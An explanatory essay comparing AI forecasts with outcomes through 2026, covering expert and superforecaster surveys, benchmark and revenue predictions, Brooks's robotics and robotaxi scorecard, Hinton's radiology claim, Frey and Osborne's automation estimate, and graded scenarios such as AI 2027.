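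The climate questions are a rough control for undue caution about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. General caution therefore cannot explain their pessimism about AI.

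Across all 38 questions, the experts were not significantly more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but their individual members did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The questions somewhat favored the simple methods, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the results give little guidance on whose long-range views to trust.

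### Forecasters who came closer

People who already expected rapid progress made much smaller errors. In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It received 421 responses, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

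| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
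| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column tests calibration. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, so about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. The share was close to that on the benchmarks, but respondents were clearly overconfident on revenue.

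The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. These mixed results don't fit well with the claim that everyone underestimates AI. However, the FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of the date they were forecasting. The forecasts of people who answered afterwards were somewhat too high.

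The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the group was this bullish. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. On another question about AI's effect on the world, respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

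Forecasts on Metaculus had shown a similar split. Early analyses of its AI questions, beginning in 2021, mostly studied accuracy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy examined the direction of the errors in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. The pattern suggests that they overestimated how much computation better scores would require, an error similar to one in Cotra's model.

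### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that began recording forecasts in June 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The organisers chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so critics have less reason than with the AI Digest survey to object that enthusiasts volunteered for it.

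In one of the first three waves, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts differed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed in November.

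One event with a 20% probability doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since such events should happen a fifth of the time. How soon it happened is stronger evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If they had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given a solution in the first year only about a 4% chance. Todd, who usually expected more than the panel did, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. The panel was also too pessimistic about FrontierMath. Its median forecast was a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that four years early. But both forecasts were about mathematics, and the same advance in reasoning probably explains both errors.

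The panel's forecasts for software also soon looked too low. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete with an 80% success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need. When the panel's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen more than four-fifths of the way to the experts' year-end forecast.

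The same wave also covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% some time in the later 2050s.

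Experts whose short-range forecasts had often proved too slow still expected human-level AI to be decades away. They may be repeating the error on a larger scale, or they may think that benchmarks and mathematics problems leave out most of what professionals do. In that case, unexpectedly fast progress on a benchmark should change their date for human-level AI only a little. Todd's ranking of the groups may be out of date, because the superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than the experts. Since mid-2025, the superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts have.

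### Dates that keep moving

Metaculus users have changed their forecasts for general AI far more. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasts went from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, even under definitions that require robotics. Forecasts based on computing power have also moved and now typically fall in the 2030s.

Repeated revisions in one direction are evidence of error. A well-informed forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because anyone who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it now. The repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that the older forecasts gave too little weight to rapid progress. The newest date could still be wrong, since forecasters can overreact to an impressive result. The AI Digest's respondents, for example, overreacted slightly to o3.

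More revisions came in November 2026. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published an essay that month predicting superintelligence by 2030 at the latest, and possibly in 2027, partly because of the Navier–Stokes solution, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). Patel had earlier said that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted.

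People who change their minds dramatically get more coverage than people who don't, so these cases cannot show how far expert opinion as a whole has moved. It is also unclear how much a surprise in mathematics should change a forecast date for superintelligence. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy over that single year gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

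## The case that AI is still overpromised

Most forecasts that proved too pessimistic were about benchmarks and mathematics. People who think AI is still overpromised usually point instead to products that companies announced and didn't deliver, and to jobs that forecasters expected AI to have taken by now.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who began working in AI in 1976, has kept an unusually thorough public record of such misses. He co-founded iRobot, which has put tens of millions of cleaning robots in people's homes. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change run at very different speeds, and that people who confuse them predict badly. A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build in months. A well-engineered software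 product typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of large-scale use.

People also mistake a demonstration for a product, even though the company giving the demonstration chooses the conditions. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, complains that the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. A household robot sold as a product has to work in homes its makers have never seen.

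One reader objected that adoption is getting faster. Brooks replied that people had wrongly believed "this time is different" about every technology he had listed. That is a fair reason to ask optimists for evidence, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because he chose which technologies to list.

Brooks published his dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, some say "by" a given year, and a few say it won't happen in his lifetime. He marks each one accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and never changes the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but were overall "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had found them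 very pessimistic. In mid-2026 he scored seven more early because he thought their outcomes were already clear. That left 19 unscored, none due before 2030.

Brooks's scorecard is good evidence that other people were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that he can predict when things will happen, because a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early. For example, he predicted that before 2025 nobody would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door. By mid-2026 he had still seen no plausible demonstration, so the prediction was accurate, but it would stay accurate even if nobody ever demonstrated such a robot.

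Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now accepts that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He does not count his prediction as simply wrong, because remote staff help the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The cars do depend on remote staff, but his 2018 wording did not exclude remote help, so it seems fairer to score the prediction as too pessimistic.

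### Self-driving cars

The industry's own forecasts were much further off, but in the optimistic direction. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true by then. The table lists other well-known promises.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by the deadline |
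| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Its Cruise service began charging for driverless rides in 2022; GM closed it in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover, 2018: up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | A few dozen cars in 2025, with a safety monitor aboard |

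The Waymo forecast is the easiest to measure. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) promised the cars in "the first two years of production", and Fortune (2018) reported that they would join the fleet from 2020. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) said only "the next few years". Nusca (2026) reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. That is a little over 70,000 a day, about 7% of the number Waymo had talked of, four years after the deadline.

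Waymo has still grown fast. FutureSearch traces its weekly rides from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026, though Waymo has not announced a higher round number since. By September it was open in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Brooks had expected ten by the end of the year. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and Waymo would have to more than triple its total in 2027 to prove him wrong.

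Tesla remains well behind Waymo, which was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and might never arrive, but by December it was operating in Austin and Dallas, according to *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari). Tesla has not said how many of the robotaxis' autonomous miles it supervised, so Brooks could still dispute whether this counts as realistic deployment.

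Slow adoption explains only part of the industry's error. The cars also could not do what executives had promised. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May over similar incidents. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but its cars have still failed in situations that most people handle easily.

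### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have now passed. Hinton had drawn a conclusion about jobs from a forecast about AI's ability to read scans.

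AI has become very useful for reading some kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who did not, with 44% fewer readings. But radiologists still read the scans, and the trial covered only one kind of screening. Judged on AI's skill alone, Hinton's five-year forecast was clearly too optimistic. Ten years was a much better guess, although no single trial could show that AI now beats radiologists across everything they interpret.

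The conclusion about jobs was wrong. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

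### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning that automating it would be technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Their paper says that it does not estimate how many jobs employers will actually automate, but many people have since cited it as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

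Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality or persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations to which the model gave a probability of automation above 70%. It extends the researchers' judgements about 70 jobs to the rest of the economy, and does not account for wages, regulation or the cost of the machines. A later study for the OECD, which looked at how tasks differ among people with the same job title, put the figure at 9%.

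Frey and Osborne's 47% figure would look badly wrong so far as a forecast of job losses, since American payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. It can't be settled as a claim about technical possibility until about 2033. Their ranking of occupations has held up poorly, however. The model gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation but software developers and writers only about 4%, because it treated creativity as an obstacle. AI systems became good at writing code and prose well before robotaxis were common. Frey and Osborne were probably too pessimistic about AI's ability to do some of the jobs they rated safest.

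### Deadlines that passed in 2025

More recent forecasts have also predicted progress too early. In April 2025, a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which two years of predicted progress would take about three. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in.

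Results for individual predictions varied widely around that average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gives an average of 75% on the original data, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse guide. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect slower growth in computing power to delay it by about another year.

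In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a dozen public forecasts about 2025 and found nine too optimistic. One commentator had predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Taylor warns that the sample leans towards optimists, because people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive results. Taylor's own forecast, by contrast, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle.

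A count of misses also doesn't show how large they were. One of the nine forecasters gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI solved one just over eight months after that deadline. The researchers who had expected this around 2054 missed by far more.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense", since counting lines of code does not measure how much of the work AI does. Amodei didn't make clear whose code he meant. The forecast failed for the software industry as a whole. At Anthropic it was a few months late: in October 2025 Amodei said it was true of many teams there, and in January 2026 the company put the overall figure at 70 to 90%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

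Other leaders' forecasts have had mixed results. In spring 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Judged by the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, he was a few months too early. Musk said the same year that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Less than a month remains, and no released system comes close to meeting his definition. Todd's finding that company leaders' predictions usually come true months late fits Amodei's and Schmidt's forecasts much better than Musk's.

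### Scoring the sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has made testable predictions. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus also predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four by the end of 2025. Taylor judges that prediction correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

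Marcus's bet looks less safe than it did. The Navier–Stokes solution is at least a candidate for the discovery task, though judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts. The tasks that call for a prize-worthy book or screenplay still favor him, because taste matters there and no computer can check the answer.

Marcus did worse when he said in November 2024 that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Within two years the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 2% to 94%. He replies that he meant the returns from training ever larger models on more data, and that the later gains came from adding reasoning steps and symbolic tools such as code, which he had long recommended. He has a point about the method, but anyone who had used his claim to forecast what AI could do in 2026 would have been far too pessimistic.

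Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued that language models face limits in principle. In a January 2022 podcast he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He was wrong about that example, because language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He reasonably defends his general view by arguing that a system can describe the physical world without understanding it well enough to act in it, and he points out that no robot can yet do ordinary household chores.

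He also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P = (1 − e)ⁿ*

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000. The formula is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes has a much lower *e*. By May 2026 a model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If such a task took 100,000 tokens, *e* would be about two in a million. LeCun's most specific forecast is still unresolved. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use the kind of language model then in use as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, developers have shown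 little sign of abandoning these models.

### Do the errors depend on the kind of forecast?

These cases suggest that both sides are partly right, because forecasts of AI's capabilities tend to be too pessimistic and forecasts of its deployment too optimistic. Hinton's prediction about AI reading scans was closer than his prediction about radiologists' jobs. Forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, while executives overestimated how soon robotaxis would fill the roads.

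Several results do not fit this pattern. Self-driving cars were late partly because the technology took longer than expected to develop. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a software benchmark and slightly too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the pattern. The AI Digest's respondents also underestimated revenue, which measures how much people pay to use AI, by almost half. Benchmark forecasts can also be wrong for social reasons. Epoch AI found that some respondents set their forecasts for the cybersecurity test Cybench too low because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

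Brooks's distinction between software and hardware explains some of these exceptions. A company can sell access to a language model to anyone with an internet connection, so revenue can rise soon after the model improves. A robotaxi service needs vehicles, depots and permits in each city, and replacing a radiologist would require hospitals to reorganise the work that AI does not do. By this explanation, forecasts are most likely to be too optimistic when success depends on the physical world or on many institutions changing how they operate. However, the explanation was offered after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known.

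*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, December 2026) makes a related distinction between technical forecasts, which have held up well, and political, geopolitical and cultural ones, which mostly have not. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which happened as described. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the country's leading developers still compete.

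According to Nardo, the difference arises because forecasters could extend a steady trend in computing power or test scores, but had no comparable trend for predicting how voters would react to job losses or whether two governments would negotiate. Revenue again does not fit neatly into this division, because Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes a correct forecast that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. Kokotajlo was the lead author of both scenarios, so the contrast may partly reflect one forecaster's strengths.
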